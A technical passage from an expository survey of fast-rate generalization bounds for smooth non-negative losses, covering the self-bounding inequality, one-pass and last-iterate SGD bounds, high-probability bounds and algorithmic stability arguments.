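f(v) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (β/2)‖v − w‖² = f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β).

Since f(v) cannot be negative, the right-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. If the gradient were large where the loss is small, a single step could push the loss below zero. The proof does not use convexity.

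*Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) points out that the inequality is an equality for the squared loss. The squared gradient norm is 4‖x‖²(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², which is 2β times the loss when β = 2‖x‖². The step in the proof then gives a w that fits the example exactly.

If the minimum of f is above zero, the same proof bounds the squared gradient by 2β times f(w) minus that minimum. When a single point w* minimizes f(·, z) for every z, this becomes ‖∇f(w, z)‖² ≤ 2β(f(w, z) − f(w*, z)). Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023) call this the weak growth condition in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, an earlier version of their paper on lower bounds.

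The point v may lie outside the constraint set, so the proof requires the loss to be non-negative there too. In the example with w in [0, 1], subtracting 1 from the loss gives (w + 1)² − 1, which is non-negative on [0, 1] and zero at w = 0. The inequality would then require a slope of zero at w = 0, but the slope is 2. The proof fails because its step goes to w = −1, where the new loss is −1.

*Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) therefore requires the losses to be non-negative outside the domain as well. Srebro and colleagues state the inequality, with a 4 in place of the 2, for a loss on the constraint set, but their proof also evaluates the loss outside it. The assumption need not hold on the whole space because, as *Adaptivity and Universality* (2025) explains, the proof only moves from w to w − (1/β)∇f(w). If gradients on the constraint set have norm at most G, it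 is enough for the assumption to hold within a distance of G/β from the set. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) also describes this relaxation.

### What the inequality does for learning

In GD, removing example i from the average changes the next step by (η/n)‖∇f(w, zᵢ)‖, which is at most (η/n)√(2βf(w, zᵢ)). With β = 2, the gradient norm is at most 0.2 for an example with loss 0.01 and at most 0.02 for one with loss 0.0001. As the fit improves, each example has less influence on the next step.

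*Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) adds up, over a whole run, the step size times the expected squared gradient norm of a single training example. The self-bounding inequality limits this sum to 2βη times the sum of the expected training losses along the path, so the loss along the path matters as well as the loss at the end.

Applying the inequality at w* and averaging over the examples gives σ*² ≤ 2βF*. If the best risk is small, the noise at the optimum is therefore also small. For the squared loss with unit-length inputs, σ*² is exactly 4F*.

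Srebro and colleagues also use the inequality for a heuristic argument that explains the form of the optimistic rate. The classical bound for L-Lipschitz losses is BL/√n. Near the solution, what should matter is the size of the gradients there, so replace L by √(2βr), where r is the population risk of the output. This gives

r ≤ F* + B√(2βr/n).

Since r appears on both sides, we can solve for it:

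r − F* ≤ 2βB²/n + √(2βB²F*/n).

This is the optimistic rate up to constants. The heuristic requires small gradients on the individual examples. A small gradient of F is not enough, because large individual gradients can cancel in the average. The losses are non-negative, so they cannot cancel, and if they average to r, smoothness implies that the squared norms of the individual gradients average to at most 2βr.

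The gradient of the absolute loss does not shrink as the prediction error shrinks. When ‖x‖ = 1, its norm is 1 whether the error is 0.5 or 0.0001, while the squared loss has gradient norms of 1 and 0.0002 at those errors.

However, a kink is a problem only near the minimum. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls a convex function self-bounded if it satisfies the inequality for some constant, and notes that such a function need not be smooth. An example is the function f(w) that equals w² up to w = 1 and 3w − 2 after that. Its slope jumps from 2 to 3 at w = 1, but its squared slope is at most 9f(w) everywhere.

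Fast rates are also possible without smoothness if the dimension d is small compared with n. Sakaue studies online learning, where the learner picks w before seeing each loss, and the regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed w. On the unit ball, if the losses are convex with gradient norms of at most 1 and a single w minimizes all of them, Sakaue's algorithm has regret of order √d. If the examples are also independent, the average of the learner's choices has excess risk of order √d/n.

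For a fixed d this is a 1/n rate. But the hard absolute-loss problem described earlier has d = 2n directions, so √d/n is of order 1/√n, which matches the lower bound for that problem. Smoothness therefore matters in the realizable case because it removes the dimension from the fast rate. Sakaue's method is also more elaborate than gradient descent, because it combines several learners and adds and removes quadratic penalties as it runs.

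### Fitting random labels

A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones. According to the handbook, this holds generically for least squares once d > n. The minimum training loss is then zero, even if the labels are unrelated to the inputs.

Let x be one of d = 100n² coordinate directions, chosen at random, and let y be +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. No predictor can have risk below 1, and w = 0 attains it, so F* = 1. With probability at least 99.5%, the n training inputs are all different and therefore orthonormal. The vector

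w_S = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ

then fits every training label. Its norm is √n, and no vector that fits all the labels has a smaller norm, since n of its coordinates must be +1 or −1. With β = 2, the expression β‖w_S‖²/n equals 2 for every n. A bound of this form cannot certify a small gap, and it should not, because w_S has training loss 0 and population risk slightly above 1.

(The excess risk of w_S is only n/d, or 1/(100n), because a new input seldom lands on a direction that the model has memorized. The bound does not capture this kind of harmless memorization.)

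GD also takes a long time to reach w_S. With η = 1/2, each step multiplies all the training errors by 1 − 1/n, so the training loss after t steps is (1 − 1/n)^(2t). After n steps it is still about 0.14, and its average over those steps is about 0.43. Reaching 0.0001 takes about 4.6n steps. The minimum training loss is zero here, but the loss along GD's path is not small during the n steps for which the theory guarantees a fast rate.

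The distinction is easy to miss in published rates. Nikolakakis and colleagues measure interpolation by the expected minimum training loss, ε_c. They summarize the excess risk of GD with step size 1/(2β) as a constant times (Tε_c + 1)/n + 1/T. Setting ε_c = 0 and T = n gives a 1/n rate only if the constant stays bounded. The constant contains the expected squared distance from the starting point to a minimizer of the training loss, and they remark that this distance must not grow with n. With random labels, the squared distance is n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows, even when ε_c = 0.

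The full theorem bounds the gap by

8(1/n + 2T/n²)(3βD² + Tε_c),

where D² is that expected squared distance. It bounds the optimization error by 3βD²/T.

These bounds have a consequence for F*. Suppose that GD starts at w = 0, and that for every n the minimum training loss is zero at an expected squared norm of at most D². Run GD for T = n steps and call the output ŵ. Its expected training loss is at most 3βD²/n, and the gap is at most 72βD²/n, so

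F* ≤ E[F(ŵ)] ≤ 75βD²/n.

The left side does not depend on n and the right side goes to zero, so F* = 0. Conversely, if F(w*) = 0, then w* fits every training set at norm B. Zero training loss is therefore strong evidence about F* only if the norm needed to achieve it stays bounded as the data set grows. If F* is above zero and the model still fits every training set, the expected squared norm must be at least F*n/(75β). With random labels and β = 2, this lower bound is n/150, and the actual value is n.

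### Label noise and the slow rate

Real labels usually contain some noise, so F* is often small but not zero. The next table splits the optimistic rate into its two terms for βB² = 1 and n = 10,000. The noise column gives the standard deviation of label noise that produces each F* under the squared loss, and the last column shows how many times smaller the bound would be with four times as much data.

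| Label noise | F* | Fast term βB²/n | Slow term √(βB²F*/n) | Bound | Reduction from 4n examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0051 | 2.0 |

Fairly ordinary data can produce the last row. If a linear function predicts labels of +1 and −1 perfectly, flipping about 7% of them at random raises F* to 0.25. The slow term is the larger one once n exceeds βB²/F*, which is only 4 examples when F* = 0.25, so any fixed amount of noise eventually leads to the slow rate.

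This is because the gradients no longer vanish at the solution. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and unit-length inputs, the squared gradient norm of an example at w* averages 1, however large n is. SGD keeps moving even if it starts at w*, and only smaller steps or averaging over many examples can suppress this. Schliserman and Koren give the classical rate for the average of the SGD iterates as 1/T + σ*/√T, leaving out the dependence on β and B. Because σ*² ≤ 2βF*, this rate is never worse than the optimistic rate in order of magnitude.

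Noise limits other algorithms too. In Srebro and colleagues' lower-bound construction, x is one of d coordinate directions. The label for direction i is ±1/(2√d), with an unknown sign, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and d = √n/s.

With n = 10,000 and s = 0.5, there are 200 directions, and each appears about 50 times in the training set. The true values are ±0.035, but the average of 50 noisy labels has a standard error of 0.071, so even its sign is wrong about 31% of the time. A model that predicts these averages has excess risk 0.071², or 0.005, which is also the slow term in the last row of the table. Always predicting zero has a lower excess risk, 0.00125, and even the best possible estimate only reduces this to about 0.001. With four times as many examples, the construction uses twice as many directions, and all three excess risks fall by half. Without noise, a single example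 would reveal the value for its direction exactly.

With a smooth loss that is flatter than the squared loss, excess risk can fall as slowly as 1/√n even with one parameter. Srebro and colleagues use a loss that is quadratic for errors up to 1/2 and linear beyond that. In a simple case of their example, x is always 1 and y is +1 with probability 1/2 + 0.2/√n, and −1 otherwise. The population risk is then linear in w between −1/2 and 1/2, and slightly lower at the positive end. At n = 10,000 the probability of a +1 is 0.502, and the training set contains more −1 labels about a third of the time. When it does, the minimizer of the training loss is at or below −1/2 and its excess risk is at least 0.004. This lower bound shrinks like 1/√n as n grows.

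## One pass of stochastic gradient descent

One-pass SGD has the shortest proof of a fast rate. The proof combines convexity, the self-bounding inequality, and the fact that the algorithm uses each example only once.

### Deriving the rate

Assume that the losses are convex, β-smooth and non-negative. SGD starts at w₁ and sets w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t for t = 1, …, n, where g_t = ∇f(w_t, z_t). Expanding the squared distance to the best solution after one step gives

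‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

The middle term is the progress toward w*, and the last term is the cost of taking a finite step. Convexity bounds the progress from below, and the self-bounding inequality bounds the cost from above:

⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ ≥ f(w_t, z_t) − f(w*, z_t),  ‖g_t‖² ≤ 2βf(w_t, z_t).

Substituting both gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η(1 − ηβ)f(w_t, z_t) + 2ηf(w*, z_t).

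Now add up the n steps. All the distances cancel except the first, which is B², and the last, which is at least zero. Therefore

2η(1 − ηβ) Σ f(w_t, z_t) ≤ B² + 2η Σ f(w*, z_t).

Nothing has been random so far, so this inequality holds for any sequence of examples, even one that an adversary chooses. Randomness enters when we take expectations. Since w_t depends only on the examples before z_t, the expected value of f(w_t, z_t) is E[F(w_t)]. The expected value of f(w*, z_t) is F*. Let w̄ be the average of w₁, …, wₙ. By convexity, F(w̄) is at most the average of the F(w_t), so for any η below 1/β

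E[F(w̄)] ≤ (F* + B²/(2ηn)) / (1 − ηβ).

In the realizable case F* is zero, and the best step size is η = 1/(2β), which gives E[F(w̄)] ≤ 2βB²/n. With βB² = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0002.

This result has a simple geometric interpretation for least squares with unit-length inputs. In this case β = 2, and a step of size η = 1/2 moves w to the nearest point that fits the current example exactly. If w* also fits the example, Pythagoras' theorem shows that the squared distance to w* falls by exactly the loss f(w_t, z_t). The squared distance starts at B² and can't fall below zero, so the losses over the whole SGD run add up to at most B², regardless of the number of examples or parameters.

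The average loss in this picture is at most B²/n, or βB²/(2n), a quarter of the general bound. The derivation above does not cover the step size η = 1/β, because 1 − ηβ is then zero. But smooth convex functions satisfy a stronger inequality than the one we used, with an extra ‖g_t‖²/(2β) on the right-hand side of the convexity bound. If w* has zero loss on every example and η is at most 1/β, the stronger inequality gives

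‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2ηf(w_t, z_t).

The bound βB²/(2n) therefore holds at η = 1/β for all smooth realizable problems.

### Choosing the step size

If F* is positive, the step size η = 1/(2β) only guarantees a risk of 2F* + 2βB²/n, so the excess risk could stay near F* however large n is. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise. Minimizing the bound on E[F(w̄)] over η gives

η = 1 / (β + √(β² + 2βnF*/B²)),

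and with this step size

E[F(w̄)] − F* ≤ 2βB²/n + √(2βB²F*/n).

This is the optimistic rate, with explicit constants. The next table shows how much the tuning helps when βB² = 1 and n = 10,000. It uses the exact minimum, which is slightly below the simplified formula.

| F* | Best step size | Excess risk bound, best step | Excess risk bound, η = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50/β | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
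| 0.0001 | 0.37/β | 0.00027 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.066/β | 0.0015 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.014/β | 0.0072 | 0.25 |

The result is due to Srebro and colleagues, whose paper also appeared under the title *Smoothness, Low Noise and Fast Rates*. They state the bound as 4βB²/n + 2√(βB²F*/n), where B² is a bound on half the squared norm of w*. After conversion, the two bounds are identical. If B is read as the norm itself, the printed bound is still correct and is what the derivation gives with their looser self-bounding inequality.

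However, the printed step size seems to be missing a factor of B² in the numerator. When F* = 0, it equals 1/(2βB²), which exceeds 2/β if their B² is below 1/4, and SGD can then diverge. Multiplying the printed step size by B² gives the best step size above. Choosing this step size in practice requires knowing β, B and, as Srebro and colleagues point out, an upper bound on F*.

They also compare their guarantee with earlier work on smooth stochastic optimization, where the error after n gradients is of order β/n² + σ/√n and σ² bounds the variance of the gradients. In the realizable case this variance is zero at w*, but at other w the gradients of different examples differ, so a σ² that bounds the variance at every w does not vanish. The derivation above avoids this problem because it bounds each gradient by the loss at the current w.

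For least squares in low dimension, SGD can reach a 1/n rate even with noisy labels. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, keep the step size constant and average the w's. The w's keep fluctuating around w*, but their errors cancel in the average because the gradient of the squared loss is linear in w. With other losses, the average generally converges to a point slightly away from w*.

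For unit-length inputs and label noise of standard deviation s, their bound on the excess squared error is (4/n)(s√d + B)². With n = 10,000, s = 0.5 and B² = 1/2, this is 0.0021 for d = 10 and 0.11 for d = 1,000. The dimension-free bound is 0.0072 in the same setting, so it is tighter when d is above about 50.

### Why the dimension does not appear

The proof doesn't need uniform convergence because each example is new when SGD uses it. The loss f(w_t, z_t) is therefore an unbiased estimate of F(w_t), as if w_t had been fixed in advance. The proof uses only n such estimates, one for each w_t.

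One-pass SGD can't systematically move toward the bad minimizers in Feldman's examples, because their location depends on all n examples and the iterate at step t doesn't depend on later ones. If an iterate did have high population risk, its loss on the next example would be high on average. The derivation shows that these losses total at most B²/(2η(1 − ηβ)) in the realizable case, so SGD can't stay at points with high population risk for long.

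The bound could still depend on the dimension d through B or β. If each additional parameter makes w* longer, B grows with d and so does the bound. The guarantee is dimension-free only when B and β are held fixed.

### The last iterate

The derivation bounds the risk of the average of the iterates w, but in practice people usually keep the last one. The last iterate can have higher risk because a step that brings w closer to w* can still raise the risk.

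For example, suppose all the labels are zero, so that w* = 0. The input is (1, 0) with probability 0.99 and (1, 1)/√2 with probability 0.01. At w = (0, 1) the risk is 0.005. If the rare input comes next, a step of size 1/2 moves w to (−1/2, 1/2). This is closer to w*, but the risk rises to about 0.25 because the error on the common input is now large. Averaged over the two possible inputs, the step raises the risk from 0.005 to 0.0074. Smaller steps add less error on the common input.

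Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave the first nearly optimal bound for the last iterate with general smooth convex losses. In the realizable case, for any step size below 2/β and T steps (T = n for one pass), they prove

E[F(w_T)] ≤ 3B² / (η(2 − βη)T^(1 − βη/2)).

The rate is 1/√T at step size η = 1/β and T^(−3/4) at η = 1/(2β), and it approaches 1/T only as η becomes small. With η = 1/(β log₂T), the bound is at most 6βB² log₂T/T. For T = 10,000 and βB² = 1, the general formula reaches its minimum of 0.0021 near η = 0.19/β.

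Much of the interest is in the step size η = 1/β, even though smaller steps have better guarantees. With this step size, SGD on least squares with unit-length inputs is the Kaczmarz method, which Stefan Kaczmarz proposed in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. Each step moves to the nearest point that satisfies one of the equations. SGD with this step size also describes a model that learns a series of linear regression tasks and fits each one completely before the next.

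For least squares at this step size, earlier bounds on the last iterate had improved from T^(−1/4) to T^(−3/4). Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached the optimal 1/T with a proof found by two AI models. Gemini Deep Think reduced the question to an inequality from functional analysis, but justified the inequality with a theorem that is not in the paper it cited. ChatGPT Pro, which had at first said that the problem was open, then proved the inequality.

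The proof starts by observing that, for unit-length inputs, the expected risk after T steps equals the expected drop in squared distance to w* during the next step. Because the examples are independent and identically distributed, deleting any one step from a run of T + 1 steps leaves a run with the same distribution as an ordinary run of T steps. This expected drop therefore equals the average effect of a deletion over all T + 1 positions. The hard part is to show that the T + 1 effects sum to at most 3B², which bounds the expected risk by 3B²/(T + 1).

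### Deleting a block of examples

In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren extended the 1/T rate to all smooth convex losses, up to a factor of log³T, for every constant step size below 2/β. Their proof deletes whole blocks of examples because the updates are no longer linear in w, so the effects of single deletions do not simply add up.

In the realizable case with η = 1/β, let G_t denote the root-mean-square size of the gradient ∇f(w_t, z_t) over the randomness of the run. The bound for the average iterate implies that G_t², averaged over the steps of the run, is of order β²B²/T. The goal is to show that the final value, G_T², can't be much larger than this average.

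Run a second copy of SGD that skips the h examples starting at step r and afterwards uses the same examples as the original. The comparison relies on two properties of the copy:

- The copy is always h updates behind. Since the examples are independent, its gradient at step s has root-mean-square size G_{s−h}.
- The copy and the original take their later steps on the same examples. For smooth convex losses, such a step never moves two points further apart, and it brings them closer whenever their gradients differ. Specifically, their squared distance falls by at least 1/β² times the squared difference of the gradients.

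The two runs start their shared steps at the points w_r and w_{r+h}. Their squared distance can't fall below zero, so the squared gradient differences over all the later steps add up to at most β²‖w_{r+h} − w_r‖². Schliserman and Koren also prove that the expected value of ‖w_{r+h} − w_r‖² is at most 4h·E[F(w_r)]/β. Together these bounds give

Σ (G_{s+h} − G_s)² ≤ 4βh·E[F(w_r)],

where the sum runs over the steps from r to T − h. Choosing r as the best step in the first quarter of the run makes E[F(w_r)] of order βB²/T. The gradient sizes h steps apart are then close for most s.

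The proof links the last step to the rest of the run by averaging G over the last 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. By the inequality above, doubling the window changes the average by at most √(β·E[F(w_r)]), which is of order βB/√T. With T = 10,000, 12 doublings give a window of 4,096 steps, where the bound for the average iterate applies. So G_T is at most of order βB·log T/√T. Squaring this gives log²T, and converting the gradient bound back to a risk bound adds the last logarithm. Attia and colleagues had previously compared the last iterate with a number of earlier iterates that grows like a power of T, which made their bound larger by a power of T.

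With noise, the bound in the new theorem has an additional term of order ησ*², up to logarithms. Tuning the step size then gives a rate of 1/T + σ*/√T, up to logarithms, which is the same as for the average iterate. Whether the logarithms are necessary for smooth losses is an open question, but no bound can improve on the order 1/T.

### What the bounds are worth at 10,000 steps

The next table evaluates the bounds for the realizable case with βB² = 1 and T = 10,000. Logarithms are natural unless marked.

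| Output | Losses | Step size | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average iterate | Smooth convex | 1/β | βB²/(2T) | 0.00005 |
| Last iterate, Attia and colleagues | Smooth convex | 1/(β log₂T) | 6βB² log₂T/T | 0.008 |
| Last iterate, Attia and colleagues | Smooth convex | 1/β | 3βB²/√T | 0.03 |
| Last iterate, Schliserman and Koren | Smooth convex | 1/β | 1056βB² log³(eT)/T | 112 |
| Last iterate, Schliserman and Koren | Quadratic | 1/β | 9βB²/(2T) | 0.00045 |
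| Last iterate, Dereziński and Dong | Least squares, unit-length inputs | 1/β | 3βB²/(2(T + 1)) | 0.00015 |

The value of 112 is useless as a guarantee because smoothness alone limits the risk at the starting point to βB²/2, or 0.5. In the realizable case, SGD never moves further from w*, so the same limit holds throughout the run. The new bound first drops below 0.5 after about 11 million steps, and below the older bound of 3βB²/√T after about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps.

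The theorem therefore establishes how the risk scales with T, but its constant is too large for the bound to be informative for runs of realistic length. For such runs, the average iterate has by far the best guarantee, and the last iterate also has a good one for least squares. The large constant doesn't imply that the last iterate performs badly. For example, suppose x is one of 10,000 coordinate directions, chosen at random, and all the coordinates of w* are equal. Each step with η = 1/2 sets the sampled coordinate to its exact value. After 10,000 steps, about 37% of the coordinates have not been sampled, and the expected risk is about 0.00002.

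### High-probability bounds

All the bounds so far are on the expected risk, and an unlucky run could do much worse. Markov's inequality turns an expected risk of βB²/(2n) into a bound of βB²/(2nδ) that fails with probability at most δ. With βB² = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.005 for δ = 0.01 but 50 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

In November 2026 Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, replaced the factor 1/δ by a logarithm without adding any assumptions. For smooth realizable problems and η = 1/β, the average iterate satisfies

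F(w̄) ≤ (1 + (4/3)log(1/δ)) βB²/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.00071, and for δ = 10⁻⁶ it is still only 0.0019.

The proof starts from the fact that the losses SGD incurs sum to at most βB²/2 in every run. These losses could still be lower than the population risks F(w_t) by chance. A standard concentration argument bounds the average difference only to order 1/√n, which is too weak to give the fast rate.

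The iterates help here because they never move away from w*. Every w_t stays within distance B of w*, so by smoothness every loss f(w_t, z_t) lies between 0 and M = βB²/2. A random number between 0 and M with mean F(w_t) has variance at most M·F(w_t), so the chance fluctuations shrink along with the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the differences F(w_t) − f(w_t, z_t) is at most

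½ Σ F(w_t) + (4/3)M log(1/δ).

Moving the first term to the other side and dividing by n/2 gives the theorem.

The argument works for any step size rule that keeps the distance to w* from growing. One example is the stochastic Polyak step size, which does not require knowing β. When the minimum loss on every example is zero, this step size is the current loss divided by the squared gradient norm. By the self-bounding inequality, these steps are at least 1/(2β), and the bound for δ = 0.01 rises only to 0.0010.

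When there is noise at the optimum, the iterates can drift away from w*. For this case, Galli and colleagues assume that large gradients at w* are exponentially rare and choose smaller steps, so that the iterates probably stay within a distance of order B. The resulting bound is of order 1/n + σ*/√n, up to factors of log(1/δ), but its constants are large. For least squares with F* = 0.01 and the settings above, the bound is at least 0.4 for δ = 0.01, whereas the bound on the expected excess risk is 0.0015.

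### When the examples come back

The derivation does not cover training that uses each example many times, as most training does. If the same example comes twice in a row in least squares with η = 1/2, its second loss is zero regardless of the population risk of w, so that loss is not an unbiased estimate of the risk.

For multi-pass SGD, the same derivation bounds the training loss instead of the population risk, provided each step draws an example at random from the training set. The training set then takes the place of the distribution, and every step is a fresh draw from it. If some w at distance B from the start fits all n examples, the average iterate has an expected training loss of at most 2βB²/T after T steps. This holds even for the random labels in the earlier example, where B² = n and β = 2. The bound there is 4n/T, which goes to zero as T grows, even though no w has a population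 risk below 1.

A single pass can also be enough to fit the training set. For quadratic losses that are all zero at a common minimizer, Schliserman and Koren show that with η = 1/β, the expected training loss of the last iterate after one pass is at most 10βB²/n. For these losses, this rules out the underfitting that occurs with one-pass SGD in Koren and colleagues' non-smooth construction. Training loss and population risk are then both of order 1/n, so the generalization gap is also small. On later passes, bounding the population risk requires a separate argument that w does not depend too strongly on any one example.

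## Full-batch and multi-pass training: the stability argument

In full-batch and multi-pass training, w already depends on the examples whose gradients come next, so the one-pass argument does not apply. Algorithmic stability measures how strong this dependence is by replacing one training example with a new one, training again from the same starting point, and comparing the two outputs. If they are close, the algorithm can't have fitted the replaced example much better than it would fit a new one.

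### The replacement identity

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same set with an independent new example zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. Write ŵ and ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the outputs of the algorithm on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾. Then the expected generalization gap equals the average effect of a replacement:

E[F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − f(ŵ, zᵢ)].

The proof uses the fact that ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ does not depend on zᵢ. This makes zᵢ a new example for ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, so the expected value of f(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) is E[F(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾)], which equals E[F(ŵ)] because S⁽ⁱ⁾ has the same distribution as S. The remaining terms f(ŵ, zᵢ) average to F_S(ŵ) by definition. The proof requires neither convexity nor smoothness.

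The earlier example with random labels illustrates the identity. The smallest vector that fits all n labels has zero loss on zᵢ. If zᵢ is missing from the training set, the model almost always predicts 0 in that direction and has loss 1 on zᵢ, so the gap is about 1.

The identity involves only the points the algorithm outputs, whereas uniform convergence has to control the gap at every point of the ball. In Feldman's smooth example, when d is large enough, some direction is almost always missing from the training set. Suppose an algorithm outputs such a direction, ŵ. Then ŵ has zero loss on zᵢ, but ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ does not depend on zᵢ, so zᵢ penalizes it with probability 1/2 and its expected loss on zᵢ is 1/128. GD started at the origin stays there for every training set, so all the terms in the identity are zero, even though the ball still contains the bad minimizers.

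### Two definitions of stability

An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if

E[f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples in SGD. By the replacement identity, the expected gap of such an algorithm is at most ε in absolute value. Hardt and colleagues take the definition from Bousquet and Elisseeff, who in 2002 applied it to exact minimizers of regularized training losses. They extended the method to algorithms that stop before reaching a minimizer.

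Uniform stability is a worst-case requirement over training sets. The fast rates need a definition that can take advantage of a good fit to typical data. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced on-average model stability for this purpose. It measures the distance between the two parameter vectors, averaged over the data and over the replaced position:

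ε² = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖².

Later work on other algorithms uses the same definition. For instance, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* combines it with the self-bounding inequality.

### A gradient step does not move two runs apart

Most of a stability proof follows two runs whose training sets differ in one example. At most steps of SGD, both runs use the same example. For smooth convex losses, such a step can't increase the distance between the runs as long as η is at most 2/β. If it could, a small initial difference might grow exponentially.

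The first step of the proof is to show that for any two points v and w

⟨∇f(v) − ∇f(w), v − w⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².

This follows from the self-bounding inequality. Let h(v) be the height of f at v above its tangent at w. Because f is convex, h is non-negative. It is also β-smooth, and its gradient at v is ∇f(v) − ∇f(w). The self-bounding inequality therefore gives

‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β(f(v) − f(w) − ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩).

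Exchanging v and w gives a second inequality with the same left-hand side. Adding the two cancels the values of f, and dividing by 2β gives the claim.

Now take a step of size η from both points, and write Δ for the difference ∇f(v) − ∇f(w). The new squared distance is

‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨Δ, v − w⟩ + η²‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖Δ‖².

For η between 0 and 2/β the last term can only reduce the distance, so the step is non-expansive.

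In least squares with unit-length inputs, a step leaves the difference between the two runs unchanged in every direction perpendicular to x. It multiplies the component along x by 1 − 2η. Here 2/β = 1, and the factor stays between −1 and 1 exactly when η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1.1 the factor is −1.2, and the runs move apart. (Steps can also be expansive for losses with kinks or without convexity, where the argument breaks down.)

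### The slow rate from a Lipschitz constant

Hardt and colleagues assume that the loss is also L-Lipschitz. Suppose that SGD draws its examples at random and that the two training sets differ only in position i. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets share, and the distance between the runs does not grow. With probability 1/n, it uses example i. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2LηT/n. Multiplying by L turns this into a bound on the difference in loss:

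expected gap ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

The bound also holds if SGD shuffles the examples and cycles through them, since it then uses example i once per pass. After k passes, the bound is 2L²ηk. For GD, the gradient step on the n − 1 shared examples is non-expansive because their loss is convex and β-smooth. The replaced example adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance between the iterates at each step, so the total after T steps is again at most 2LηT/n, without any randomness.

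For η up to 1/β, GD never increases the training loss, and its loss after T steps is at most F_S(w*) + B²/(2ηT). Adding the bound on the gap gives

E[F(ŵ)] − F* ≤ 2L²ηT/n + B²/(2ηT).

The best choice is ηT = B√n/(2L), and the excess risk is then at most 2BL/√n. Ignoring B and L, this means stopping at a horizon of √n. For multi-pass SGD and its average iterate, Hardt and colleagues obtain a similar bound,

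(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T),

where D is the distance to the minimizer of the training loss. The square root falls from 1.73 after n steps to 1.45 after ten times as many, and never below 1.41. The classical one-pass bound has a factor of 1 there, so repeated passes do not improve the guarantee, apart from one detail. The multi-pass bound measures excess over the expected minimum training loss, which may be well below F*.

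Hardt and colleagues also measured stability in neural networks, where the convex theorem does not apply. On image data sets and a language-modelling task, they trained two copies of a model with the same random seed, on training sets that differed in one random example. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, and it tended to rise and fall with the generalization gap. Halving the step size typically halved the gap, as a bound proportional to ηT would predict. The models could drift apart much faster when the replaced example came at the start of training instead of later.

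The Lipschitz bound does not improve even when a perfect solution exists (F* = 0). The product of its two terms is B²L²/n for every ηT, so their sum is at least 2BL/√n. Lei and Ying point out this 1/√n limit and note that it also applies to an earlier refinement by Kuzborskij and Lampert, which replaces one factor of L with a bound on the standard deviation of the gradients. Both bounds allow for large gradients at every step, although in the realizable case the gradients shrink as training proceeds.

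### Using the gradients that training actually meets

Nikolakakis and colleagues proved the fast rate for GD by tracking the gradients along the path. The version below covers the realizable case, where f(w*, z) = 0 for every z, with a step size of at most 1/β.

Let w_t and w_t⁽ⁱ⁾ be the two runs, and let δ_t be the distance between them. The shared examples do not increase it, so

δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + (η/n)(‖∇f(w_t, zᵢ)‖ + ‖∇f(w_t⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ′)‖).

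The Lipschitz argument replaced both norms by L. Here we keep them, add up the T steps and square the sum. Swapping zᵢ and zᵢ′ exchanges the two runs, so the two gradient norms have the same distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖² ≤ (4η²T/n²) Σ_t E‖∇f(w_t, zᵢ)‖².

Next, average over i. By the self-bounding inequality, the squared gradient norms of the training examples average to at most 2βF_S(w_t). Therefore

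ε² ≤ (8βη²T/n²) Σ_t E[F_S(w_t)].

The optimization guarantee bounds the sum. As in the one-pass proof, each GD step reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 2ηF_S(w_t), so the training losses of all T steps add up to at most B²/(2η). This gives

ε² ≤ 4βB²ηT/n².

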